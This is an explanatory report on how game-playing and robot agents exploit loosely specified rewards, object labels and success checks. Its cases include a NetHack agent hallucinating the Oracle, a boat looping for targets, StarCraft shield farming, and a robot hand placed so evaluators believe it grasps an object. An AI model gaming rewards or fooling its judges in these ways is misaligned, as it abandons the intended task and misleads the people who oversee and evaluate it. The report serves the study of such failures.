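# How game-playing agents misuse tools and objects when goals and object meanings are loosely specified

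## Games, goals, objects and what grounding means

Software agents in games and other simulated worlds sometimes score well by doing something quite different from what their designers wanted. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to find the Oracle, a character several levels underground in the dungeon game NetHack. The agent almost never left the first level. Instead, it killed and ate a monster whose flesh causes hallucinations, then stayed near another creature until that creature looked like the Oracle. The program judging the task detected an Oracle nearby and recorded a success.

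This agent was skilled enough to survive the thousands of turns it took for the right monster to turn up, so the problem lay elsewhere. A few terms help to identify it. The intended goal is what the designer wanted the agent to bring about, even if nobody wrote it down. The specification is everything that tells the agent its task, including the reward, instructions, rules and training environment. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses "task specification" in a similarly broad sense, which is useful because an oddly built object in the simulator can mislead an agent just as a badly chosen reward can. The success check is the part of the specification that decides whether the agent has completed the task, and it can be code, a person or a model.

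### The reinforcement learning loop

Many game-playing agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a single number called the reward. Sutton and Barto (2018) give the standard account in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and chooses an action. One step later, the environment returns a reward and a new state. In many games, the agent doesn't receive the full state, only an observation such as the pixels on the screen or the part of the dungeon in view.

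The agent's policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent has observed. Training adjusts the policy to raise the reward, a number that the reward function calculates from what happens in the environment.

Training maximises a long-run total of rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, averaged over the game's random outcomes. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that a small γ makes the agent favour immediate rewards and a large one gives later rewards more weight. If opening a chest gives one point after a delay of ten steps, that point counts for about 0.35 now when γ is 0.9, and about 0.90 when γ is 0.99. At the lower setting, an immediate half-point from a trinket outweighs the chest. The choice of γ is therefore part of specifying the task, even when a designer makes it for technical convenience.

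Sutton and Barto warn against using the reward to teach an agent how to achieve its goal. A chess program should earn reward only for winning. If it also earned reward for capturing pieces, it might find a way to capture them but still lose the game. Capturing pieces is a proxy, a measurable substitute for the intended goal that usually, but not always, accompanies it.

The advice is sound, but it is easiest to follow in chess, where the rules already define winning. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) argues that designers of machine-learning systems usually have to specify a simplified proxy for what they want, and that good proxies get harder to find as tasks get more complex. Rewarding an agent only at the end of a long task also creates a practical problem, because the agent may never reach the end by accident and then has nothing to learn from.

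### Agents that arrive with knowledge

Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a locked door. When an agent that starts from scratch first finds a key, it does not know that the key could help with the door and has to learn this through interaction. People already know this, and large language models absorb much of the same common sense from the enormous quantities of human text they learn from.

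In a language-model agent, a large language model, often one that also takes in images, chooses the actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that writes the prompt, processes the answer, calls external tools, tracks the state and runs the loop. In reinforcement learning terms, the model can serve as the policy. The harness puts the current state and the latest reward into a prompt, and the model returns an action.

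Such an agent can improve without any change to the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), because the harness can add earlier actions and their results to the prompt. Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning does change the weights.

The two kinds of agent can therefore misunderstand a key for different reasons. The agent that starts from scratch learns what a key is only from the reward and the environment. The language-model agent already starts with a notion of a key, which may not fit the game. Some systems combine the two. In the NetHack experiment, the language model only compared pairs of the game's text messages and picked the more promising one in each pair. A second network turned those preferences into a reward, and the agent that played the game, which had no background knowledge, trained on that reward combined with the task's own. A language model's assumptions about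 objects can thus influence an agent through the reward as well as through the choice of actions.

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that common sense does not protect against absurd solutions, and that models with broad knowledge often give the learning process a richer set of exploits. They gathered 26 anecdotes of surprising behaviour across machine learning, most of them first-hand accounts from the scientists involved. The collection is good evidence that such behaviour happens, but it can't show how often, because they chose the cases for being surprising.

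### Why researchers use games, and what they change

*GameWorld* (2026) notes that games have long served as test beds for AI. The reasons are mostly practical. A game restarts at once, and mistakes in it do no physical damage. Agents can also practise far more in a game than a robot could with real objects. The NetHack agent whose games supplied the messages for the language model to compare had trained for a billion steps, which would be impossible for a robot handling real keys. Many games also generate new levels automatically, so researchers can test whether an agent has learned something general or memorised a route.

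Agents have become very good at games. Reinforcement learning produced programs that beat top professionals at Go in the 2010s. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists, among recent work, a paper by Faldor, Singh and Raileanu in which, according to its title, a team of Gemini 4 Argon agents "beats Minecraft". With this progress, according to *GameWorld*, the bottleneck has moved from training agents to evaluating them reliably.

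Games made for people seldom come with a goal that an agent can learn from. Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building with them, has no single goal, so players make up their own. Getting a diamond takes a person around ten minutes of continuous play, and Dharna and colleagues point out that an agent may perform tens of thousands of actions along the way without receiving any positive reward. Researchers therefore add their own rewards, such as rewards for obtaining particular items.

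NetHack keeps a score, but an agent can score highly without playing well. When Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent on the score alone, it hurried down the dungeon after gold and new levels, without the experience it needed to survive there. The research version of the game also offers separate tasks, including one that awards 50 points for finding the Oracle and nothing for anything else.

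Researchers may also change the interface, for example by shortening the agent's list of actions, which leaves it with no way to use some of the objects it meets. Each of these changes adds to the specification, and the people who make them usually didn't design the game. The original designers could leave a great deal to the good sense of human players, who know without a rule that a hallucinated Oracle is not the Oracle.

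### Affordances and symbols

The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, "for good or ill". In Gibson's *The Theory of Affordances* (1979), an affordance depends on the animal's body. A knee-high surface affords sitting, for example, but a surface that is knee-high for a child is not knee-high for an adult. An affordance does not depend on what anybody currently needs, or on what anybody calls the object. A stone can be a missile, a paperweight or a hammer, and one can learn all these uses without classifying the stone. Gibson also notes that people can misperceive affordances, as when somebody mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway and walks into it. For a game agent, an affordance is a use that an object makes possible for that agent, such as climbing a ramp. The simulator's physics and the agent's list of actions determine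 what is possible, regardless of the object category, meaning the class to which the simulator, the success check or the agent assigns the object.

Grounding concerns how names get their meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols inside a system could mean something to the system itself, and not only to the people who interpret them. He compared this to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols. His proposed solution was to connect symbols to sensory experience. To name a horse, a system must pick out the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys, and it must learn most such features from experience. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that the original argument was aimed only at symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.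 Philosophers also dispute whether words have meaning for modern language models, but one can study misused objects without settling that question. For this purpose, a grounding error can be defined more narrowly and practically as a mismatch between a label, word or internal representation and the object or use it is supposed to refer to.

### One instruction through five links

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built a maze game very close to the instruction "fetch the key and open the chest". An agent that comes across a key adds it to its inventory. If it then comes across a chest, the chest opens and the game deletes one key. Only opened chests earn reward. In such a game, five links connect what the designer wants to what the agent does, and each can fail by itself.

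The chain begins with the designer's intention. The designer may want the contents of the chest, or may only want to demonstrate that the agent can plan two steps ahead. If the designer has never considered whether the agent may take the key from another player or smash the lid, the intention is incomplete, and careful programming cannot fix that.

The designer next turns the wish into a reward function and perhaps a sentence of instructions. A designer who fears that the agent will never stumble on a chest might add a point for each key. The agent can then raise its score by taking a long detour to collect useless keys. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses this rule as its example of a proxy goal. Under the true goal, keys matter only because they open chests.

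The simulator's object labels are easier to overlook. The code uses them to determine what counts as a chest. If a programmer makes a decorative crate by copying the chest and leaves the tag "chest" on the copy, the rule "give a reward when a chest opens" also rewards opening the crate, even though the rule is written exactly as the designer meant it.

The agent does not normally see the tags. It sees pixels or characters, which can be ambiguous. NetHack's display, for example, uses @ for both the player's character and the Oracle. In the maze, the agent could not tell a key from a candlestick if both were drawn in the same few yellow pixels. A language-model agent may get even less information if its harness turns the screen into a text description and leaves out the colour that shows which key fits.

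The last link is the behaviour the agent learns, which can fail even when the other four links hold. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys are scarce, "collect every key" and "open every chest" require much the same moves, so training with a correct reward did little to favour one goal over the other. The difference became visible only when the researchers reversed the proportions and the agent pursued surplus keys.

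Rudner and Toner use a shorter chain: what the designer wants, what the designer writes down, and what the system does. That is enough for many purposes, but it omits the labels and the agent's perception, where errors about objects tend to arise.

Four kinds of failure are easy to confuse. In specification gaming, which many sources call reward hacking, the agent scores well on the specification but defeats the intended goal, for instance by opening crates all day. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent was trained with a correct reward but competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, as with the surplus keys. A grounding error is a mistake in what a label or representation refers to, as with the tag on the crate, whatever the agent then does. Plain lack of skill means the agent gets stuck or dies before it achieves much.

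These four categories can overlap. The crate example involves both a grounding error in the simulator, which is the cause, and specification gaming by the agent, which is the result. Reward helps distinguish the other cases. An agent that games its specification collects a lot of reward. An agent whose goal has misgeneralised collects little in the new situation but still acts with clear purpose and competence, while an unskilled agent collects little and shows neither.

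How much a failure matters depends partly on what the agent is for and how capable it is. Krakovna and colleagues observe that when a game serves only to test a learning algorithm, an agent that wins through a loophole is a good sign, because the algorithm has done what the researchers asked. But the same behavior is a failure for someone who wants the chest open. Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad states, while the incompetent agent risks only accidents.

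## Success checks that test how things look

A success check is normally most reliable when it uses the game's own record of where objects are and what condition they are in, but that record is often unavailable. *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on an agent that plays many different 3D games from the screen image alone, describes the usual ways of handling this. In research environments, the team could test the true state, such as the position of a cube the agent had to lift. Commercial games generally don't expose this information, so the team wrote programs that searched the screen for particular text or pixel colours. Where such a program wasn't easy to write, five people watched a video of each attempt and rated it.

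An agent can make the right text appear by accident, such as by clicking through menus until the correct one flashes up. The team's earlier checks recorded a success as soon as they detected the text. For suitable tasks, the newer checks require the text to stay on the screen for several seconds, and some also limit how many actions the agent may take after finishing. These changes, along with longer and harder sequences of tasks, lowered the scores of the team's previous agent, SIMA 1. Some of its earlier successes may therefore have been accidental, although the team doesn't separate the effect of the stricter checks from that of the harder tasks.

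Accidents like this add noise to a measurement. They are a bigger problem in training, because an agent rewarded for an accident will learn to repeat it.

### The hallucinated Oracle

These compromises were unnecessary in NetHack, because the game records what every creature really is. But the check for the Oracle task tested what a nearby character looked like. Reaching the real Oracle requires going below the fifth level, taking the correct branch of two and surviving more dangerous monsters. Klissarov and colleagues traced how their agent passed the check with a hallucinated Oracle instead.

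The agent waits for a yellow mold. Once the agent has eaten the corpse, the word "Hallu" appears at the bottom of the screen, and the game starts to draw other creatures incorrectly, so an ordinary monster may look like a yeti. The agent normally attacks monsters, but while hallucinating it stays near one and doesn't fight, even if the monster attacks. If the agent survives and the hallucination lasts long enough, the game eventually draws the monster as the Oracle, and the check marks the task complete.

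Waiting works because, according to Dharna and colleagues, each monster takes on a new random appearance at every time step. NetHack has hundreds of kinds of monster. Suppose the game chooses evenly among 380 appearances. A given monster then has a 1/380 chance of looking like the Oracle on each turn, and the chance that it does so at least once in 200 turns is 1 − (379/380)²⁰⁰, or about 41%. With two monsters close by, the chance is about 65%. The real odds depend on how long the hallucination lasts and whether the agent survives it, but an agent that can stay alive next to a monster has a good chance of getting the reward.

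Klissarov and colleagues report a success rate of about 30%, while Dharna and colleagues give 40% in a 2026 retelling. The lower figure is safer to use because it comes from the original experiment and averages ten training runs. Either rate would have looked like a breakthrough, since no earlier method had made meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations. The researchers discovered what was happening only when they inspected the agent's behaviour.

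They call this phenomenon *misalignment by composition*, in which two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour on their own lead to unwanted behaviour when combined. Here the agent trained on the sum of 0.1 times the reward derived from the language model's preferences and 10 times the task's own reward. An agent that trained on the task's reward alone did not find the trick.

The check would have accepted a hallucinated Oracle all along. The name describes what happened, but adding the rewards together did not create this flaw. An agent trained only on the task's reward never exploited it because it made no real progress by any route. The language model's reward made the agent capable enough to do so. This reward was higher for messages about opening doors and killing monsters, and agents that trained on it lived longer. It also shrank each time a message recurred within a game, which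 encouraged variety. Two of the highest-ranked messages offer the player a corpse to eat, which may be why the agent tried the mold.

The agent also found the Oracle much more consistently with preferences from a language model of 70 billion parameters than with preferences from models of 13 or 7 billion. The larger model's better general knowledge made it easier for the agent to reach a flaw that weaker agents had not reached.

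Klissarov and colleagues then changed the task so that success counted only if the agent stood by the Oracle and was not hallucinating. Agents trained on the combined reward still succeeded, though less often, so the method could learn the intended journey. Checking the creature's real identity would have blocked tricks they hadn't seen as well as the one the new condition rules out.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the flawed check but reworded the prompt that asked the language model to compare messages. The new prompt meant almost the same thing, but among other small changes, it used the word "message" instead of "description" and asked the model to comment on its uncertainty. An agent trained on the resulting reward went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. Testing a check by training a single agent against it can therefore miss a flaw. If the researchers had started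 with the second prompt, they would have seen the behaviour they wanted and had little reason to suspect the check.

### Minecraft items that nobody made

An inventory check can also be misleading, though it seems safer than a check that relies on how a monster looks. In 2022, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI built a Minecraft agent called VPT (Video Pre-Training). They first trained a model to guess which keys and mouse movements the player used at each moment of a gameplay video. They used this model to label a huge collection of online videos, then trained a second network to imitate the players. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to teach the second network tasks such as getting a diamond, with rewards for obtaining items along the way.

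Dharna and colleagues, who include the VPT co-author Jeff Clune, explain how this went wrong. If a player clicks on an item in Minecraft's recipe book and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills up, the item shows in the inventory even though the player has not made it or spent any materials. The game does not count this as crafting, and the player cannot use the item. But the reward function counted the item as obtained because it appeared in the inventory.

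The false success ended the task in NetHack, but in Minecraft it got in the way of every later step. Making a wooden pickaxe requires a working crafting table, and the agent had only the picture of one. The researchers suspect this is the main reason reinforcement learning failed when it started from the general video model. The agent did not even learn the steps leading up to a pickaxe, one of the easier tools in the game.

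A second version of the agent avoided this shortcut. The team had trained this "early-game model" on only the first few minutes of human play, when people reliably make crafting tables and simple tools, so it began reinforcement learning with a stronger tendency to craft things properly. The researchers attribute the difference to total reward. A phantom crafting table earns a reward immediately, but only a real one leads to tools, ores and further rewards. The shortcut therefore reduces total reward only for an agent that already reaches those later rewards often enough.

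This hypothesis fits both outcomes, but it is still only a hypothesis. It also complicates the lesson from NetHack, where extra competence exposed a flaw in the check. In Minecraft, competence at the right moment meant the agent had nothing to gain from exploiting the same kind of flaw, because a phantom table is useless for the rest of the task. A phantom Oracle is enough to complete the NetHack task.

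### A raised face and a garden of dry tomatoes

Access to the simulator's true state doesn't help if the check measures the wrong part of it. Krakovna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Popov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face when the robot was not touching the block. When the red block rests on the blue one, its bottom face is one block above the table. The robot instead learned to flip the red block over and leave it there, which also raised that face and was much easier than picking up the block and placing it accurately.

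If the two blocks are the same size, the red block's bottom face is at the same height whether the block is stacked on the other or lying upside down beside it, so no height threshold could have distinguished the two. The measurement was accurate, but the check contained what this report calls a grounding error. The designers used "bottom" to mean whichever side was underneath, while the code applied the label to the side that was underneath at the start, even after the block turned over.

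Krakovna and colleagues write that a fuller description would also require the block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Both conditions are obvious once somebody has seen the robot pass the check without stacking the blocks. But a person asked to stack two blocks would meet them without being told, so a designer can easily forget to write them down.

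*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a much simpler world, a small garden made of squares, where the agent can change the evidence used to reward it. The agent waters a tomato plant by walking onto its square, and at every step each plant has a 3% chance of drying out. The reward for each step is the number of plants that appear to be watered. If the agent walks onto the square containing a bucket, the bucket goes over its head and all the plants look watered, whatever their real condition. A second score, hidden from the agent, counts the plants that really are watered.

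The agent earns the highest possible reward at every step it stands in the bucket square, even as the garden dries out. A plant that was wet when the agent arrived has a 0.97ⁿ chance of staying wet for n steps. That chance is about one half after 23 steps and less than 5% after 100, the maximum episode length.

Leike and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on a group of small environments that included this one. With some tuning, both became good at raising the visible reward, but they did poorly on the hidden scores. The researchers had expected this, since nothing in either algorithm was designed to handle the problem. They also question their own test by asking how the agent is supposed to know that the bucket isn't a clever solution, like switching on a sprinkler. The two would look the same to the agent, because in both cases it steps onto a square and every plant turns wet.

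The objection is a good one, and greater intelligence alone would not answer it. The agent needs some evidence about the plants that is unaffected by the bucket. Leike and colleagues point to work by Everitt and colleagues in which an agent can learn about the reward in one situation while it is in another, so it has a chance to notice and discard a corrupted report. A learner that depends entirely on its current view lacks this protection. The NetHack agent was in a similar position, because eating the mold changed its view of the dungeon and the check relied on that view.

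### People behind a single camera

An alternative to writing down every condition is to let people judge the result. Krakovna and colleagues note that recognising a good outcome is often easier than specifying one. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tried this approach on several simulated tasks, including grasping an object with a robot hand. A person repeatedly watched two short video clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal. The system learned a reward from these choices and trained the agent on it.

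The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object. The person watching had no other angle to compare. Dharna and colleagues quote the OpenAI team, who described this as a policy that tricks the evaluators. The agent did not need any notion of a person being fooled to have this effect. People preferred clips in which the hand seemed to hold the object, and training made those positions more common. The team solved this problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

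The SIMA team collected five ratings for each video because people don't always agree about whether an agent has succeeded. Averaging the ratings helps when one rater is careless or strict, but not when the video itself is misleading. All five raters can then make the same mistake, and the average will look more reliable than it is.

The grasping case is a first-hand report, with no figure for how often the behaviour occurred. People also cannot practically judge every step of training. For both reasons, researchers have turned to models that can judge far more attempts than people can and whose mistakes are easier to count.

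### Models as judges

The simplest method compares a picture with a sentence. One network turns the goal, such as "milk the cow", into a list of numbers, another does the same for the game's image, and the reward is higher when the two lists are more similar. The SIMA 2 paper traces this approach through several projects, including MineDojo, the set of Minecraft tasks and tools that Fan and colleagues released in 2022. A close view of a cow fits the words rather well, so an agent might earn much of the reward by just standing in front of one.

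A more direct method is to show the attempt to a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text and answers in text, and ask whether the agent succeeded. According to *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), researchers first trained such models to classify a task as complete or incomplete, and later to estimate progress as well, so that an agent could receive some reward before it finished. The paper itself uses an unmodified model only to verify success.

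The models can make mistakes that a person would notice at once. *RoboReward* (2026), which studies models as judges of robot videos, gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model made for robotics. In one video, the robot holds a toy monkey above a towel without clearly putting it down, and the model gives it five points out of five. In another, the robot successfully pulls a drawer open and gets two. The low score slows learning, but the high score is worse for an agent in training because it rewards stopping early.

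Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, studied how such mistakes affect training. They used a vision-language model's verdicts as the only reward for a simulated robot learning to fit a nut over a peg. The model often labeled the task complete too soon, for example while the robot was still picking up the nut. Across five training runs, the reward rose steadily even though the robot never completed the task.

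To address this, they had a second model propose new wordings of the judge's instructions and test them on a handful of demonstrations. To favor wordings that reduced false successes, they scored each one by its rate of correct rejections plus only 0.01 times its rate of correct acceptances. Under this rule, a judge that rejects everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, although an agent could learn nothing from it. They therefore repeated the search from several starting points and kept the best result, which improved training in their simulated tasks.

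*VLAW* (2026) reports a similar bias towards "yes". When asked a direct yes-or-no question, its model judged too many failed attempts successful. Accepting an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced these false successes. This works only as long as the model gives "yes" a lower probability for failed attempts than for successful ones, and an agent trained against the judge will tend to find failed attempts that score above the threshold.

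Combining scores can also create an error that no single score contains. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) criticises systems in which good visual or physical scores can make up for a failed task. If a judge gives ten points for a clear picture, ten for plausible movement and none for completing the task, the average is still nearly seven.

Text can also mislead some judges. Dharna and colleagues retell a case from 2024 in which Pourcel and colleagues had one language model write programming puzzles and another sort them by the skills they required. In one experiment, the first model began to add comments that listed impressive skills, even when the code was a simple script that used none of them. The second model copied the list. The researchers avoided this problem by showing the second model the code without the comments. Like a "chest" tag on a decorative crate, a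 comment can misdescribe what it is attached to, and a judge that relies on it will then be wrong too.

*SOLE-R1* (2026) compares judges by how they fail. If the judge reports success but the robot has failed, the agent has exploited the reward. If both the judge and the true result show failure, the reward was probably too flat or noisy to learn from. General-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly in the first way. The paper's own model, trained for the job, failed more often in the second. All the models missed brief events, misjudged objects that were partly out of view, and gave moderate scores when objects were merely close together or lined up. Newer general-purpose models are now available, so these results are better evidence about the kinds of mistakes judges make than about which model is best.

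### Measuring what the judge gets wrong

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful measurements, although it studied robots rather than games. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The simulator recorded which drawer moved, but the model judging success, Robometer, received only eight images and the instruction. Robometer's published training method counts an attempt as successful if the model's estimated probability of success is above 0.6. In one set of attempts, this test accepted 73% of the real successes and 89% of the failures in which the robot had opened the wrong drawer.

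The 89% false-positive rate applies to one particular kind of failure, not to failures in general. An unskilled robot usually achieves very little, and Robometer gives it a low score. Because these easy cases are so common, Robometer scores a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time when both come from the robot's attempts before training. When the failure is one in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, the figure falls to 54%, barely better than chance.

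When Luo and colleagues also changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It identified the task as opening a drawer, but not which drawer the instruction meant. This grounding error in the judge matters because the robot learns from the judge's scores.

The researchers then trained the same robot policy on different rewards. Before training, it opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and failed by opening the wrong one in 14.1%. Training changed these rates by the following amounts, in percentage points.

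| Source of the reward | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another model judge | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

With either model as judge, the robot became better at the task but also more likely to do the wrong thing. A researcher who looked only at the success rate would have missed the increase in wrong behavior. The same pattern appeared on a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training with the simulator's record.

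One might expect this to happen only if the judge prefers the wrong drawer to the right one. Luo and colleagues show that much less is needed. Consider training that raises reward but penalises the policy for moving far from where it started. The ideal result of such training makes each attempt τ as likely as

p₀(τ) · e^(r(τ)/β), divided by a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

Here p₀(τ) is the probability of attempt τ before training, r(τ) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward exceeds the average over all attempts.

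In the drawer task, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. These figures and the starting rates imply that the other failures averaged about 0.18. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both scored far above the overall average, so training made both more common and the other failures rarer. For wrong-drawer failures to increase, the judge only has to score them higher than attempts that achieve nothing.

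This formula is approximate for a large network, because training can also produce behaviour that the original policy never showed. It still predicted the direction of the result in all nine main studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before any training.

One prediction involved a bright red cube that the robot had to put on a wooden block, with a slightly different red cube nearby as a decoy. The untrained policy chose between the cubes by their position, and Robometer, the judge, gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions. When the decoy was in that position, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69%. When the cubes changed places, with the same judge and instruction, these mistakes disappeared and the robot succeeded in 88% of attempts. Someone who had tested only the second arrangement would have concluded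 that Robometer could tell the cubes apart.

To confirm where the unearned reward came from, Luo and colleagues copied the simulator's state after each attempt, moved every object that the instruction did not name back to where it had started, and made new images for Robometer to score. Wrong-drawer failures then rose by only 1.9 points, about as little as with the simulator's own record. In the bad arrangement of cubes, the robot stopped stacking the decoy and its success rate rose from 19% to 82%. Remaking the images without moving anything back did not help, which confirmed that the unearned reward came from moving the wrong object. This correction requires access to the true state, which most commercial games don't provide.

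The effect isn't limited to specialised models like Robometer. In a smaller version of the experiment, the researchers also used LIV, which scores how well the final image matches the instruction, much as the picture-and-sentence rewards in Minecraft do. Mistakes with the wrong object increased in 11 of the 20 training runs, including some with Robometer and some with LIV. These results are some evidence for the worry about the cow, but they don't show how often a Minecraft agent would exploit such a reward.

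### When the judge also measures the improvement

For part of the work on SIMA 2, a game-playing agent, the team used Google's Gemini model both to suggest tasks and to score videos of the agent's attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as a success. The scoring instructions covered whether the agent had completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. The team adjusted the instructions until the scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of paired attempts. The agent then trained on its own scored attempts.

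One test used ASKA, a Viking survival game the agent had not trained on before. The agent at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on every task and averaged higher than experienced human players.

Gemini provided both the reward and these scores, so the rising curve alone cannot show that the agent improved. The nut-fitting robot produced a rising curve too. The report's main text gives no figure for how often Gemini accepts a failed attempt, and Gemini's agreement with people on a small set of videos is weak evidence that the model would correctly judge unusual behaviour that training may later produce. The score also rewards directness, so an agent may outscore a human player by wandering less, even if both complete the task.

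Better evidence comes from a second experiment in ASKA, in which Gemini also chose the practice tasks. Afterwards, the researchers gave the agent instructions by hand and watched how far it progressed through the game. It got much further than the version without this training and built a shelter within an hour. Building one requires gathering materials and using the game's menus correctly over a long period, so it is far harder to fake than a single favourable image. The agent clearly learned something real, but it is less certain how much of the increase in its score reflects that learning.

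The team repeated the method in Genie 3, a neural network that generates a world image by image in response to the player's actions. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most tasks in a separate set of natural landscapes. One of these tasks was to walk to a red mushroom. In an ordinary game, a programmer with access to the code could compare the agent's position with the mushroom's. Genie 3 provides no list of objects and their positions, so a person or model has to judge from the picture whether the agent got there.

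## Rewards paid for events that can be repeated

A reward can fail even when the program detects the right event every time, because the agent can repeat the event. Designers often give a few points for touching a target, damaging an enemy or seeing a new place, since these events usually happen on the way to the goal. But if the target reappears, the enemy recovers or the place keeps looking new, the agent can go on collecting points without ever reaching the goal.

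### The lagoon in CoastRunners

Most people who play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, understand that the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the score doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored about 20% more on average than human players.

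Dharna and colleagues argue that the agent probably wouldn't have learned to circle if the track had no lagoon or the targets had been elsewhere. A designer who reads only the reward function could easily miss the problem, because it also depends on where the targets are and how soon they reappear.

OpenAI did not report a fix, but suggested having the agent imitate human players, asking people to rate its attempts, or training it on many racing games so it can infer the goal of a race. OpenAI also suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough. That is plausible because anyone watching would notice a boat going in circles, whereas the robot hand that only seemed to hold an object fooled its human judges.

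### What a loop is worth

Discounting makes it possible to compare an endless loop with a single large prize. Suppose an agent can either collect 3 points every 10 steps forever or head for a finish line that gives 50 points at step 100 and ends the race. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the loop is worth

3 × (γ¹⁰ + γ²⁰ + γ³⁰ + …) = 3γ¹⁰ / (1 − γ¹⁰) ≈ 28.4.

The finish is worth 50γ¹⁰⁰, or about 18.3. Looping therefore wins, and it keeps winning until the prize for finishing reaches about 77.5 points.

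No discount factor γ makes the 50-point prize large enough to match the loop. A smaller γ reduces the value of the loop's later rewards, but it reduces the value of the distant finish even more. A larger γ raises the value of the finish, but it raises the value of the loop far more. At 0.999, for example, the finish is worth about 45 and the loop about 298. The prize needed to match the loop is lowest when γ is about 0.9895, and even then it is about 77.4 points.

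A time limit can help only if it is strict. If the race stops after 100 steps, the loop's ten payments are worth about 18.0 in total, slightly less than the finish. With ten more steps, the loop is worth about 19.0, which is again more than going straight to the finish. The limit would have to be so close to the fastest possible time that an agent still learning the course would rarely finish.

### Shields that grow back

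*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) is a set of battles from the strategy game StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side. The goal is to win, but the default reward also counts damage and kills. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula as 1 for each point of health an enemy loses, 10 for each kill and 200 for victory.

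Some enemies also have shields. According to *SMAClite* (2023), which describes a lighter version of the same battles, attackers must remove a unit's shield before they can reduce its health, and the shield regenerates if the unit avoids damage for long enough. Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped create the challenge, told Dharna and colleagues that the reward counted shield damage too. The agents learned to leave an enemy alive, wait for its shield to recover and damage the shield again.

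Suppose an enemy's shield holds 50 points. Ignoring discounting, draining it four times earns as much as winning the battle, and the agents can still win afterwards if time allows. Killing the enemy earns 10 points, but the agents can then earn no more from its shield.

Dharna and colleagues say a patch stopped the shield farming, but they don't explain what it changed. They add that the agents then found ways to break the simulator. The challenge also offers a simpler reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so damaging shields earns nothing by itself. However, rewards that come only at the end, like this one, give beginners little to learn from. The designers encourage researchers to use the default reward so they can compare results fairly.

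### Staying near the top of the dungeon

In NetHack, weak monsters keep appearing even on the first level, and killing them adds to the score. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the research version of the game, explains that kills and descents to new levels account for most of the score early in the game. The score has no upper limit, and Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* that an agent can therefore keep raising it without leaving the first level.

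Repeatable rewards mattered in the 2021 NetHack Challenge, which ranked agents first by how often they won the game and then by their median score. No agent won, so the median score decided the ranking. Dharna and colleagues write that many high-scoring agents "learned to 'camp'" on early levels and kill monsters there. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' own account, suggests that the agents' developers chose much of this behaviour. The top three entries were programs with handwritten rules, and the organisers describe the restriction to upper levels as intentional.

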